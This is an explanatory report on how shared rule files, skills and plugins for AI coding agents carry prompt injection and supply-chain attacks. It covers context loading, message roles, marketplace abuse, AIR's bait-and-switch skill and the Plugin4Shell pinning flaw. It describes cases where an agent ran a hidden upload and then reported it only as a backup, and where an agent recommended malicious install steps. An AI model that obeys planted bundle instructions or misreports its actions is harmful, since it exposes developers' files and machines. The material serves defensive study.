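# How shared instruction files and plugins can steer the code written by AI coding agents

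## What shared instruction bundles are and how they can be abused

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Cursor or Codex, is an AI tool that carries out a developer's request by reading a repository (the folder that holds a software project's files and their history), editing files and running commands. Developers steer these agents with standing instructions in plain text, which they commonly download from strangers, sometimes along with scripts and connections to outside services. An "instruction bundle" is any shared rule file, skill or plugin of this kind. Because the agent treats the text as guidance, whoever writes a bundle gains some influence over the code another developer ends up with and the commands that run on that developer's machine.

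### One request, and what each kind of bundle adds

Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins*, follow an ordinary request through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer asks the agent to add an endpoint (an address at which a web service answers requests), write tests, run a security review and open a pull request (a proposal to merge the change into the project). The language model inside the agent only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, assembles the model's input, runs its tools and asks the developer for approval. The model's context is all the text it receives before its next output. Each piece of the context has a message role, a label such as system, user or tool that indicates how much authority the piece has. Without any bundle, the context holds the harness's own instructions, the developer's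 request, and any files and command output the agent has gathered so far.

A rule file gives the agent standing instructions for the whole project. It is usually named AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or .cursorrules, and some researchers call it a memory file. AGENTS.md is an open format that many agents read, and its website offers a harmless sample with the commands for installing dependencies and running the tests, plus style rules such as single quotes and no semicolons. With that file in place, a developer who wants an endpoint doesn't have to mention any of this.

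A skill is a folder with a SKILL.md instruction file, and often scripts, that the agent loads when a task seems to call for it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example for PDF files in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. A short header gives the skill's name and when to use it, and the body contains instructions to run a bundled script that extracts the text. In the endpoint request, a skill with the project's conventions for web services matches the task, so its full text enters the context and the agent follows those conventions when writing the endpoint.

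A plugin is an installable package that can combine skills, commands, hooks and connections to outside tools. The one that Hereiz and colleagues use as their example has roughly this shape:

```
python-api-plugin/
  skills/     api-conventions, pr-summary
  agents/     security-agent
  hooks/      run a linter after each edit
  .mcp.json   connection to GitHub
```

A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set event. In the example, it starts a linter, a program that checks code for likely mistakes, after every edit, whether or not the model requests it. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. The agent in the example uses one to open the pull request. A helper agent does the security review in its own context and returns only the result.

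Developers cannot tell from a plugin's label what it will do. *Packaged, But Not Portable* (Sahu, 2026) examines Agent Plugins 1.0.0, an open specification that appeared on 24 July 2026. The specification standardises skills and MCP servers but leaves hooks and commands to each vendor. The manifest, the file that describes the package, lists its name, version, author and licence but not its contents, so developers have to download a plugin and look through its folders to see what it contains.

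### Why developers share bundles, and how many exist

In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain that developers download ready-made rule files because the files are long and intricate, and tailoring one to every project takes effort. Hereiz and colleagues point out that plugins also let teams use the same workflow in every project without reconfiguring the agent each time. Skills are easy to publish too, since writing one requires no programming expertise.

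Rule files spread quickly. *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (2025) counted 806 GitHub repositories with a CLAUDE.md file by 16 June 2025, and *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (2025) found 4,724 in a search at the end of that August. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports a census, taken on 16 October 2026, of 22,854 active repositories with at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Of these, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their top folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The census covers only popular projects, so its total is not directly comparable with the 2025 counts.

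The counts for skills are much larger. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites crawls of a single marketplace that found 15,082 listings in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) reports that SkillsMP, which indexes public skill files on GitHub, listed 1,640,440 skills on 6 June 2026. Sahu collected 68,072 plugin bundles from 30,655 GitHub repositories.

An index of public files shows what is available, but many of those files may have no users. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied ClawHub, the skill registry for the OpenClaw agent. The number of skills there nearly doubled within 91 days in the first half of 2026. The most popular tenth of skills drew 46.93% of all downloads, while 77.86% of skills had neither a star nor a comment. Developers therefore see no public sign that anyone else has looked at the contents of most listings.

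### What ordinary rule files contain

To recognise a malicious rule file, a reader needs to know what a normal one looks like. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2026) studied 401 open-source repositories with rules for the Cursor editor. The researchers labelled the lines from 30 repositories by hand and had a language model label the rest. On the hand-labelled set, the model's labels agreed with the researchers' substantially but far from perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.65, where 1 is full agreement). The files averaged several hundred lines per repository.

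General guidelines, such as advice on testing or error handling, appeared in 89% of the repositories, descriptions of the project in 85%, and conventions for style and structure in 84%. In 72%, the rules specified the project's libraries and tools or the commands for building and running it. Half of the repositories had directives aimed at the model, such as to ask clarifying questions or adopt the role of a Python expert. Rules on security practice and on managing dependencies matter more for security but were less common. They appeared in 34% and 31% of repositories and made up only about 2% and 1% of all lines.

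Instruction files routinely name packages and commands, which is also what an attacker would want to do. One project in the study had copied a rule containing the words "You MUST use @trigger.dev/sdk/v3" from the library's own repository. The rule is legitimate, but it has the same form as one an attacker would write to promote their own package. A missing explanation would not make an attacker's rule stand out either, since 74.0% of directives in Zarzycki's census came without a reason.

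It is harder to tell how much of this text comes from strangers. Jiang and Nam found that 28.7% of all lines were exact duplicates, and they traced some to library documentation and community collections of templates. Zarzycki looked for whole paragraphs that a project shared with at least two other owners and found them in only 3.4% of cases. Neither figure is conclusive, because a repeated line can be a stock phrase, and a search for identical paragraphs misses borrowed text that a project has since edited. Developers can also receive strangers' instructions without choosing them, because downloading someone else's repository to work on it includes its rule file.

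### Between prompt injection and a malicious dependency

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's context so that it follows an attacker's instructions instead of serving the user. In direct injection, the attacker talks to the system, for example by typing a message into a shop's chatbot to override the shop's instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an email. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) classifies a planted rule file as indirect injection because the attacker reaches the model without taking part in the developer's request.

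That description captures how the attack works, but it doesn't fully fit skills. A web page is supposed to be data, so a defence can look for instructions that don't belong there. Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025), in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, point out that a skill consists entirely of instructions, so the presence of instructions doesn't reveal an attack. *Bad Memory* (2026) raises a similar concern about rule files that load automatically, since the agent may mistake hostile text in them for trusted project guidance. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, add that the software that runs skills typically gives their text the same authority as the developer's own messages.

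There is some experimental evidence that an agent's suspicion of an instruction depends on where the instruction appears. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), agents grew suspicious when an error message contained an instruction to install an unfamiliar package. The same models were much less sceptical when such instructions appeared in a project's list of required packages or its README, the introductory file for human readers. Neither of those is a rule file, but a rule file is at least as natural a place for instructions.

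The alternative is to treat a malicious bundle as a bad software dependency, meaning a package of other people's code that a project relies on. The resemblance is close, since the developer finds the bundle in a public catalogue, installs it and keeps it, and any scripts in it may run with the developer's privileges. SkillsMP itself advises users to inspect community skills as they would any open-source code. Developers can also apply established precautions for dependencies, such as checking the publisher, reading the contents, and pinning, which means fixing an installation to one exact, reviewed version.

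Library code runs as written, but an instruction has an effect only if the model follows it. Santos de Moura and colleagues note that Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context, not enforced configuration, so an agent may ignore it. A reviewer cannot tell from the text of a rule alone how it will affect a given model on a given task. Intent is just as hard to judge, because a rule against "redundant" safety checks might come from an attacker or from an engineer who cares about speed. The resulting code could be equally weak in either case.

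The bundle needs to be understood as both a dependency and an injection. It reaches the developer's machine as a dependency, which suggests controls at that point. Those controls are not enough, because an ordinary-looking text file can redirect the agent once the model reads it.

### The attacker and the three effects

The attacker either publishes a bundle or gets a change into one that others already use, for instance through a pull request or a compromised account. Li and colleagues document malicious skills that attackers have already placed in public marketplaces. An attacker controls only text in a rule file, but may also control scripts, hooks and tool connections in a skill or plugin. The developer makes a harmless request and does not know that the bundle is malicious.

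Wang and colleagues write the agent's output as *Y* = *A*(*s*, *q*, *r*, *C*), where *s* is the system prompt (the harness's standing instructions to the model), *q* the developer's request, *r* the rule file and *C* any other material, such as source files. The attacker alters *r* and nothing else in the input. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker does not know which agent or language model the victim uses, or what the victim will ask for, but can test the attack on a different agent first. Santos de Moura and colleagues assume the attacker knows slightly more, namely what kind of weakness the task could lead to. The attacker still cannot change the request, the rest of the repository, the model or the tests.

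Such an attacker can aim at three different effects.

The first is a change of packages, in which the agent writes code that imports a package chosen by the attacker instead of the well-known one it would normally use, such as numpy, a Python library for numerical work. The attacker has already uploaded that package to a public registry, and its hidden code runs when somebody installs the package or runs the program. Models also invent package names by accident, but those names are unpredictable, whereas here the attacker picks the name in advance.

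An attacker can also try to make the agent write less secure code, which requires no malicious package or script. The bundle describes removing defensive checks as good engineering, and the attacker hopes the agent will write a program that passes its tests but contains a weakness. Damage occurs only if someone later finds and exploits that weakness. It is far from certain that this works reliably, and the first small experiment by Santos de Moura and colleagues found no consistent effect on security.

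The last effect is on the commands the agent runs while it works. Schmotz and colleagues altered a skill for editing presentations, then asked Claude Code to change a slide. The agent made the change but also ran a script that uploaded the presentation to an outside server, then reported that it had made a backup. This kind of harm happens before the session ends and may leave no trace in the code, so even a careful review of the finished program may miss it. The effects can also combine. If the agent installs a substituted package to test its own work, the attacker's code runs immediately on the developer's machine.

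Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test tasks on which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Each study defines success differently, so rates for different effects should not be compared directly. Wang and colleagues, for example, check whether the generated code contains the attacker's package, which would miss an upload like the one Schmotz and colleagues demonstrated. Measuring a detector takes two figures, the false positive rate (the share of harmless bundles it flags as malicious) and the false negative rate (the share of malicious bundles it misses).

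## How a bundle's text reaches the model

Except for code that the harness runs directly, such as a hook, a bundle can affect a developer's work only after its text enters the model's context. The harness determines which texts go in, when, and under which message role. This process, called context assembly, differs between coding agents, so even a developer who has read a rule file may not know what else the model will receive.

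### What loads at launch

When a developer starts Claude Code, the harness supplies its own system prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, it also loads the rule files, named CLAUDE.md, from the folder where the developer starts it and every folder above. It joins these files into one text, beginning with the highest folder, so the file from the starting folder comes last. The developer's personal rule file, which applies to every project, comes before the project's own. No file overrides another, and if two conflict, the model may follow either.

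A rule file can also import other files, which can import more, up to four steps deep, so someone who opens only CLAUDE.md may see just a small part of what the model receives. Claude Code asks for approval the first time a project's rule file imports something from outside the working folder. It also removes block-level HTML comments (notes for human maintainers) before loading CLAUDE.md, so a reader may see text that the model doesn't receive.

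Whether an agent reads a file also depends on the file's name. Since version 2.1.277, which *Claude Code Memory* dates to 18 September 2026, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md by default if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it. An AGENTS.md written for other agents can now steer Claude Code without any change to the repository.

Other harnesses have different rules. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also searches upward from the working folder but stops at the edge of the project. If a folder contains AGENTS.override.md, Codex loads it and ignores the AGENTS.md beside it, whereas Claude Code never loads the override file as instructions. Google's Gemini CLI also loads rule files from subfolders at launch. A maintainer who has checked a repository's instructions with one agent therefore can't assume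 another agent will receive the same ones.

Cursor and GitHub Copilot are not among the 12, so the study doesn't show how they rank a rule file. Their rules can still reach other agents. Cline, another coding agent, reads Cursor's rule files directly, and Claude Code's `/init` command copies relevant parts of both Cursor's and Copilot's rules into a new CLAUDE.md. A rule a developer downloaded for Cursor can end up in a file that looks like the project's own work.

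### What loads when the agent enters a folder

Claude Code loads a rule file in a subfolder when the agent first reads, writes or edits another file in that subfolder, rather than at launch. Displaying a file with a command such as `cat` counts as reading it. When a rule file loads, the terminal shows its path. A project can also attach a rule to a file pattern, so that a rule about database code, for example, loads only when the agent works on a matching file.

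This saves space in large projects, but it makes the instructions depend on which files the agent has opened, so two developers can make the same request and get different instructions. The subfolder may also contain a stranger's code, such as a copy of a library. Li, Cui and colleagues point out that opening a file there is enough to load the library's rule file, even if nobody ever runs the library.

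Similarly, skills in a subfolder become available once the agent reads or edits a file there, and they remain available for the rest of the session, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*.

### The two stages of loading a skill

Dozens of complete skills would crowd the developer's own work out of the model's context, so harnesses load each skill in parts. At launch, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill. In Li, Wu and colleagues' analysis of skill security, the model then makes a yes-or-no judgment about whether a skill is relevant, based on the developer's request and the skill's name and description. If the answer is yes, the agent loads the body of SKILL.md, which contains the full instructions.

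Supporting files enter the context later still, if the instructions refer to them. When the agent runs a bundled script, normally only the script's output enters the context, so the model continues from that output without having seen the code.

Anthropic estimates that each skill takes up about 100 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) at launch, and that a skill's body takes up under 5,000. This arrangement saves space in the context, but it also keeps some text from each installed skill's author there, whatever the developer is working on. In Claude Code's list of skills, that text can be up to 1,536 characters per skill, or roughly 250 words.

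A description can therefore influence the agent even if it never uses the skill. The model receives the description along with everything else, and nothing technically prevents an author from writing an instruction there or ensures that the description matches the body. Harnesses also direct the model's attention to the list of skills. *Inside Claude Code Skills* (2025) reproduces a tool definition from a Claude Code session, in which Anthropic instructed the model to check the available skills whenever a user asked it to perform a task.

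The description also determines which skill the agent chooses, because the model has little other information about each skill. An attacker can word the description so that the skill seems to fit many valuable tasks.

Schmotz and colleagues found some evidence that an attack can work from a skill's description. In the presentation experiment, their malicious line worked as well in the description as in the body. However, the task called for that skill anyway, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly the description of an unused skill affects the agent. Developers can avoid the risk with a setting that keeps a skill's description out of the context, but then only the developer can start the skill.

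Once the agent has chosen a skill, Claude Code adds the skill's body to the conversation as a single message and leaves it there for the rest of the session, so instructions needed for one task are still present during the next. A project's skill replaces any built-in Claude Code skill with the same name. For example, if a repository contains a skill called `code-review`, its review procedure replaces Anthropic's.

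### Roles and scopes

To compare harnesses, Li, Cui and colleagues describe each source of context as a triple, *S* = (*s*, *ρ*, *σ*), where *s* is the content, *ρ* is the role of the message that carries it, and *σ* is its scope, meaning how widely the harness applies it. In Claude Code, for example, a project's CLAUDE.md has the file's text as its content, "user" as its role, and the project as its scope.

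OpenAI has five roles, ranked from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. "Developer" here means whoever built the application, not the programmer using it. The assistant role holds the model's earlier output, and the tool role holds results from commands, web pages and other outside sources. Anthropic and Google have no separate developer role and don't publish such an explicit ranking, so the researchers inferred the order from other material. For example, Anthropic tells application builders that system instructions take precedence over conflicting user messages, and that untrusted content belongs in tool results.

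The scopes, from narrowest to widest, are session, project and user. User scope covers every project on one person's computer account and is unrelated to the user role. A web page the agent fetches has session scope, so its text is gone when the developer restarts the agent. The agent loads a project's rule file whenever someone starts it in that project, and a skill in the developer's home folder is available in all of their projects.

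The researchers used a language model to search each harness's source code for possible context sources. They then planted a random string in each source and inspected the harness's requests to the model to see whether the string appeared, and under which role. To find each source's scope, they launched the harness twice in one project and once in a different folder. They had listed the sources in Codex and Gemini CLI by hand, and the automated search found 28 of the 30 in Codex and 38 of the 42 in Gemini CLI.

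The search produced 463 candidates. The researchers set aside 161, mostly because an outsider couldn't put arbitrary text into them, and failed to set up a working test for another 20. The remaining 282 all delivered the planted string. Each harness had between 15 and 41 of them.

| Property | Number of the 282 sources |
|---|---|
| Role | System 183, user 60, assistant 9, tool 30 |
| Scope | User 74, project 181, session 27 |
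| Kind | Rule and memory files 68; skills, MCP servers and other third-party components 79; configuration files 97; information about the environment 38 |

The test by Li, Cui and colleagues shows that text in all 282 sources reaches the model. They call these sources vulnerable, which overstates the result, because an attacker would still have to get text into a source and the model would have to act on it. They also find, more broadly, that an agent that reads hostile text from a low-ranking or short-lived source can copy it into a place from which the harness later loads it with more authority or for longer.

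The counts are still useful to anyone reviewing a repository, because they show that rule files, skills and other third-party components make up only about half of the sources. Much of the rest is material few people would think of as instructions, such as settings, folder listings and recent commit messages. The researchers want vendors to publish a list of everything their harness loads, with the role and scope of each source. Claude Code's `/context all` command already lists the rule files loaded at launch, but not those loaded later from subfolders.

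Different products can also give the same text different ranks. A project's rule file has the user role in Claude Code and Codex but the system role in Cline, Kimi CLI and OpenClaw. Skill descriptions have the user role in Claude Code, the developer role in Codex, and the system role in Gemini CLI, Cline and Goose. These results apply to particular versions, such as Claude Code 2.1.88 and Codex 0.120.0. Newer versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline address some of the reported problems, so some of these roles may have changed.

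### A worked example: adding a CSV export

Suppose a developer opens Claude Code in the top folder of an online shop's repository and asks for a button that exports orders as a CSV file, a plain-text table. The repository has one rule file, CLAUDE.md, with the test command and some style rules. It also has two skills that the developer copied from a public collection. `data-exports` explains how the project formats downloads and includes a script that checks a finished file. `db-migrations` explains how to change the structure of the database.

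The table combines Anthropic's documentation with the roles that Li, Cui and colleagues measured. It also includes compaction, in which the harness replaces the conversation with a summary when the context fills up.

| Text | When it enters | Role | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's own instructions | At launch | System | Whole session |
| CLAUDE.md, in full | At launch | User | Whole session; the harness reads it again from disk after compaction |
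| Names and descriptions of both skills | At launch | User | Whole session |
| The request for a CSV export | When the developer sends it | User | Word for word until compaction |
| Source files for the orders page | When the agent reads them | Tool | Word for word until compaction |
| Body of `data-exports` | When the agent chooses the skill | User | Rest of the session; after compaction, the first 5,000 tokens return if space allows |
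| Output of the checking script | When the agent runs the script | Tool | Word for word until compaction |
| Body of `db-migrations` | Never | None | Not applicable |

Programs that run skills usually give the model a skill's body as a message in the user role, according to Chen and colleagues. Anthropic specifies only that the body enters as a message.

By the time the agent writes the export, five texts have the user role, counting each of the two descriptions separately, and the developer typed only one of the five. The description of `db-migrations` has been present throughout, although the task doesn't involve database structure. If the developer types a correction, such as to avoid a certain package, the summary may omit it after compaction, whereas the bundle's CLAUDE.md returns in full.

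Based on the study's results, Codex would give the two skill descriptions the developer role, so text from a public collection would rank above the user's request. Cline would give the rule file and both descriptions the system role.

### Why ranking the roles offers little protection

A model receives its whole context as a single stream of text, so model providers introduced the ranking to defend against indirect prompt injection. Li, Cui and colleagues explain that providers train models to favour the higher role when instructions conflict, and to be wary when low-ranking text calls for a risky operation. An order hidden in a web page arrives as tool output, so the model should follow the developer's request instead.

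The defence assumes that a text's role reflects how far its author should be trusted. This assumption fails when the harness gives a stranger's bundle the same role as the developer's messages, because the model can't use the role to tell the two authors apart. The harness may compound the problem by adding an instruction to follow the skill carefully. If the bundle has the system role, the model is trained to favour it over the developer's messages. Chen and colleagues compare the agent to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate powers.

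Even a correct ranking of instructions wouldn't stop every attack, because it mainly settles conflicts and a well-designed attack doesn't have to create one. The developer in the example asked for a CSV export and didn't say which package to use. A rule that names a package adds that detail without contradicting the request, so nothing in the ranking would cause the model to reject it.

Harnesses could give all bundles the lowest role, but a rule file is only useful if the agent follows it. Gemini CLI compromises by loading the chosen skill's body as tool output, so not every harness gives skill bodies the user role. However, the version that Li, Cui and colleagues tested gave skill descriptions the system role, which ranked a skill's short description above its instructions. Chen and colleagues suggest explicitly labeling the trust level of skill text. The model would still have to follow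 the labels, and today's harnesses mostly mark where each text begins and ends with plain-text tags, which a bundle's author can imitate.

Li, Wu and colleagues write that a skill's text becomes part of the system prompt and has the authority of the application's operator. The measurements show that this isn't true of every harness. But they are right more generally that, whatever message role the text is given, nothing in the context marks a skill's instructions as untrusted.

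### Why searching for instructions doesn't work on skills

Another common defence against prompt injection is to search incoming data for instructions. Schmotz and colleagues point out that a skill consists entirely of instructions. A detector that worked properly would therefore flag every skill, good or bad.

Attackers also have an easier task with skills than with email. A hostile sentence in an email has to get the model to treat data as an instruction, which can take many attempts. The model already treats a skill's text as instructions, so the attacker only has to add one that fits with the rest. Schmotz and colleagues added a line to the presentation skill that called for a backup after each edit, which is a sensible step for such a skill.

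Li, Wu and colleagues use databases to illustrate the safeguard that skills lack. A program can send a database its query and a customer's input through separate channels, so the database treats whatever the customer types as a value and never as part of the query. Skills have no such separation, because the model processes the skill author's instructions and any material the skill draws on in the same way, as natural-language text.

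The argument rules out only one kind of detector. A reviewer can still ask whether an instruction fits the skill's stated purpose, or examine what a bundled script does. Schmotz and colleagues themselves recommend scanning skills with a language model as a first step. But legitimate and malicious instructions may be almost identical, as when one skill shares a file with the developer's team and another sends it to an outsider. The scanner has to judge what the instruction is for, and the text may not contain enough information to do so. Experiments have measured how often several scanning tools get this wrong.

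### How often agents follow harmless instructions

Agents don't always follow their rule files. Anthropic doesn't give a compliance rate, but it warns that compliance is least certain for "vague or conflicting instructions". It recommends keeping each file under 200 lines, because longer files reduce compliance, and using a hook for anything that must happen every time.

The closest measurement comes from the escalation tests by Li, Cui and colleagues. They gave the agent harmless instructions, such as running a script that prints a greeting or including a certain phrase in its reply. The agent first had to copy the instruction from one source to another. The researchers then removed the original, started a new session with an unrelated task, and checked whether the agent obeyed the copy.

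With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the instruction reached the model in 1,315 of 1,761 cases, and the agent followed it in 1,034 of those (79%). With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the agent followed 1,028 of the 1,284 instructions that reached the model (80%). In Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed all 40 of the instructions that reached it, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed 31 of 36.

The rate also seemed to depend on the harness. With GPT-5.5, it ranged from 57% in Aider to 99% in OpenClaw, but each harness had its own set of sources, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

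These rates probably overstate how well agents follow an ordinary rule file. They include only cases in which the agent had already obeyed one instruction by copying the text, and printing a greeting is easier than applying dozens of style rules throughout a long task. However, the researchers used a simple template and expect that a person could write more effective instructions. They caution that the result depends on the model, the task and the position of the text, and they treat it as a reference figure. An attacker who wants a single package name or command in the output needs an instruction more like the greeting than a full style guide.

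## How bundles spread, change after review, and what has been found in them

Agents follow most of the instructions they receive, so an attacker mainly needs a way to get a bundle onto a developer's machine. The bundle may come from a marketplace, a copied repository, a collection that accepted it through a pull request, or an automatic update to something the developer installed earlier. Who checks the bundle depends on how it arrives, and sometimes nobody checks it.

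### Who checks a bundle before it reaches a developer

A marketplace, or registry, is a public catalogue from which people and agents install bundles. Some have few requirements for publishers. According to a February report in The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could upload a skill to ClawHub. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, then let signed-in users report skills, and ClawHub hides a skill by default once more than three people have reported it. Reporting helps only after several users have come across the skill and recognised what it does, possibly by installing it.

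ClawHub has since added automated checks. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two of them: VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus engines, and a scanner called ClawScan. The team studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the checks hadn't blocked. On 1 June 2026, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help with screening.

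Attackers can also copy a well-known project, alter it and publish it under a similar name. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) describes FakeGit, a campaign that the security company Island traced to roughly 7,600 malicious repositories. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers. The repositories delivered a program that installs itself permanently and then loads a second one that steals passwords and active login sessions. One repository copied the name and layout of a project with over 67,000 stars. In another case, the attacker's account name differed from a known developer's by one character.

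Other catalogues then spread the copies further. Island found more than 600 listings for FakeGit repositories on public registries such as LobeHub and MCP Market. Some of these registries automatically copy a repository's README, including the malicious download link, so a developer may see the link on a familiar site and assume someone there has reviewed it.

An agent may do the searching for the developer. When Island asked Claude Code to find a free skill for writing "cinematic" prompts, it recommended a legitimate one but, in the same answer, passed on installation steps from a malicious repository. Those steps included clicking past a Windows security warning. In other runs, it looked at that repository more closely and refused to recommend it. When Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free MCP server for Walmart, both put the same malicious repository first. These few demonstrations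 don't show how often agents make this mistake.

An attacker can use an existing collection's reputation by submitting a skill to it in a pull request. Review falls to the maintainer who accepts the request, and the new skill then appears under the star count the collection had already earned without it. The security firm AIR did this with a test skill in 2026. According to a June report in The Hacker News (2026), the collection had around 36,000 stars and 156 skills, and the maintainers merged AIR's addition after a few days.

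Claude Code and Codex update installed plugins in the background by default, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). The developer doesn't approve each new version, and the repository behind the plugin may have changed hands since installation. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* (September 2026) reports takeovers of 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents. Both figures come from AIR alone. Help Net Security describes AIR's work both as a demonstration and as a discovery of skills that others had hijacked, so the 925 takeovers may not all have been criminal attacks.

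| Route | Who can check the bundle | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace listing | The marketplace's scanners, and users who report skills | Material outside the submitted files; a skill that nobody has reported yet |
| Copied repository | The developer, or the agent that found it | A small difference in the name of the project or its owner |
| Pull request into a collection | The collection's maintainers | A link to a page that changes later |
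| Automatic update | The marketplace, if it reviews each version | A new owner; code that differs from the reviewed version |

### What Agent Plugins 1.0 standardises

Until recently, anyone offering a plugin for several coding agents had to package it separately for each. With Agent Plugins 1.0, the open specification that Sahu examined, one package works for every agent that supports it. According to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026), GitHub published the specification on 6 August with AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, and Google joined as a core maintainer the same day. Sahu dates version 1.0.0 slightly earlier.

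According to API Evangelist's *Agent Plugins*, a plugin in this format is a folder that must contain a manifest called plugin.json. It may also contain a folder of skills and a file called mcp.json that declares MCP servers. Anything that only one vendor's agent supports goes under a separate name belonging to that vendor. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins 1.0.0* lists ChatGPT and Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code, but not Claude Code, as the clients (programs that load plugins) that supported the format at launch.

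The Agent Plugins specification requires that any path in a plugin's settings to one of its own files start from the plugin's folder and stay inside it. A client must reject a path that leads elsewhere, even through a link in the file system. This prevents a plugin from passing off some other file on the developer's computer as part of the package.

The rule doesn't cover the command arguments and environment variables in the settings, however. These are values that a program receives when it starts. The specification treats them as plain strings and forbids clients from interpreting them as package paths when enforcing the rule. A plugin can therefore start an MCP server from its own folder, as the rule requires, and pass it an argument that names a file somewhere else. Whether the server can open that file depends on the permissions that the client and the operating system give it.

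In *Agent Plugins 1.0*, a post on a personal blog, Blake Crosley points out that version 1 of the format has no layer for provenance, permissions or signing, so clients have no standard way to establish where a plugin came from, limit what it may do, or verify that its publisher approved these exact files. He concludes that developers have to rely entirely on their review before installation to decide whether to trust a plugin. He also expects a common format to widen the damage from a poisoned skill, because one package can now reach users of several agents.

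The standard deliberately leaves out distribution. Vercel says that each client keeps control of installation, distribution and policy. Apache Magpie, an Apache Software Foundation project that offers its own plugin, notes that the standard doesn't define a marketplace format or an installation method. Magpie's full setup fills part of that gap by pinning a version, keeping a local snapshot and checking for later differences. The project treats the foundation's signed source release as the authoritative copy and marketplace entries as a convenience. Other publishers can do the same, but the standard doesn't require it.

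### How a skill can change after it passes review

AIR's test skill shows why a review can be accurate when it is done and still fail to protect anyone a month later. The skill, brand-landingpage, interviewed users about their brand and promised to build them a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR published its account on 22 June 2026 and said the preparation had taken less than an hour.

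The skill's files contained no malicious code. They told the agent to install the Stitch software by following the documentation at a web address that belonged to AIR, not Google. At first, that address led to Google's genuine documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those that the skills.sh marketplace uses, found nothing wrong with the files.

AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. Once enough of them had installed it, AIR replaced the page behind the link with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR. According to The Hacker News, a real attacker could have used the same access to read files or get into a company's internal systems, if the agent could reach them.

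Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, reread the skill's text and found very little that a careful reader could have noticed. The skill told the agent to trust the current documentation over its own memory, to install missing software without troubling the user, and never to display secret keys. A conscientious engineer might write the same instructions in a harmless skill for a new tool. Only the link's address was wrong, and a reviewer would have had to know where Google hosts Stitch to spot the error. Even someone who followed the link during the review would have seen the real documentation.

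AIR says the skill reached more than 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted the agents from the email addresses that the script sent back, and nobody independent has confirmed the total. The Hacker News advises scepticism because AIR was about to launch a managed skill marketplace and promoted it in the same write-up. AIR's later claim that it had "seized control" of the agents also overstates what the script did, which was to collect email addresses.

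The method is easier to verify than the total. Hoppe traced the pull request, the review and the skill file on GitHub. Help Net Security wrote on 18 September that the bundle had been removed, but the file was still in the collection when Hoppe published his article five days later. Anthropic already warns in its documentation that skills that fetch outside web pages are risky, because the pages can change after someone has vetted the skill. According to The Hacker News, criminals had been hosting the harmful part of a skill on an outside site for months before AIR's test.

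### Pinning and the Plugin4Shell flaw

A marketplace pins a plugin by recording its commit hash, a 40-character identifier for the repository snapshot that a reviewer approved. Pinning protects against later changes to a bundle's own files. It would not have stopped AIR's test skill, because AIR changed a web page, not the skill's files.

On 17 September 2026 AIR reported a flaw, which it called Plugin4Shell, that also defeated the main purpose of pinning, which is to ensure that the reviewed version is installed. It affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four agents requested the pinned snapshot but didn't check that they had received it. Git, which manages the repository's history, can interpret the same identifier in more than one way. Someone who controls the plugin's repository could use this to supply different code, and the agent would still report that it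 had installed the reviewed version.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the remedy as a single line of code. After downloading a plugin, the agent should identify the snapshot actually on disk, compare it with the pin, and stop if the two differ.

The flaw also affected plugins that developers had already installed. AIR calls it "zero-click" because the agent repeats the same download step during background updates. When the marketplace moves its pin to a newer version, the agent downloads the plugin again and can receive the attacker's code without any action by the developer. The attacker must control the plugin's repository, either by publishing a useful plugin and later making it malicious, or by taking over someone else's repository.

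GitHub rejects the kind of name that the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot relies on, but Bitbucket and self-hosted servers allow it. A marketplace could therefore reduce the risk for those three agents by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub. This wouldn't help users of Gemini CLI, which has a different version of the flaw, and it would exclude hosts that the agents officially support.

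| Agent | Vendor's response by late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix |
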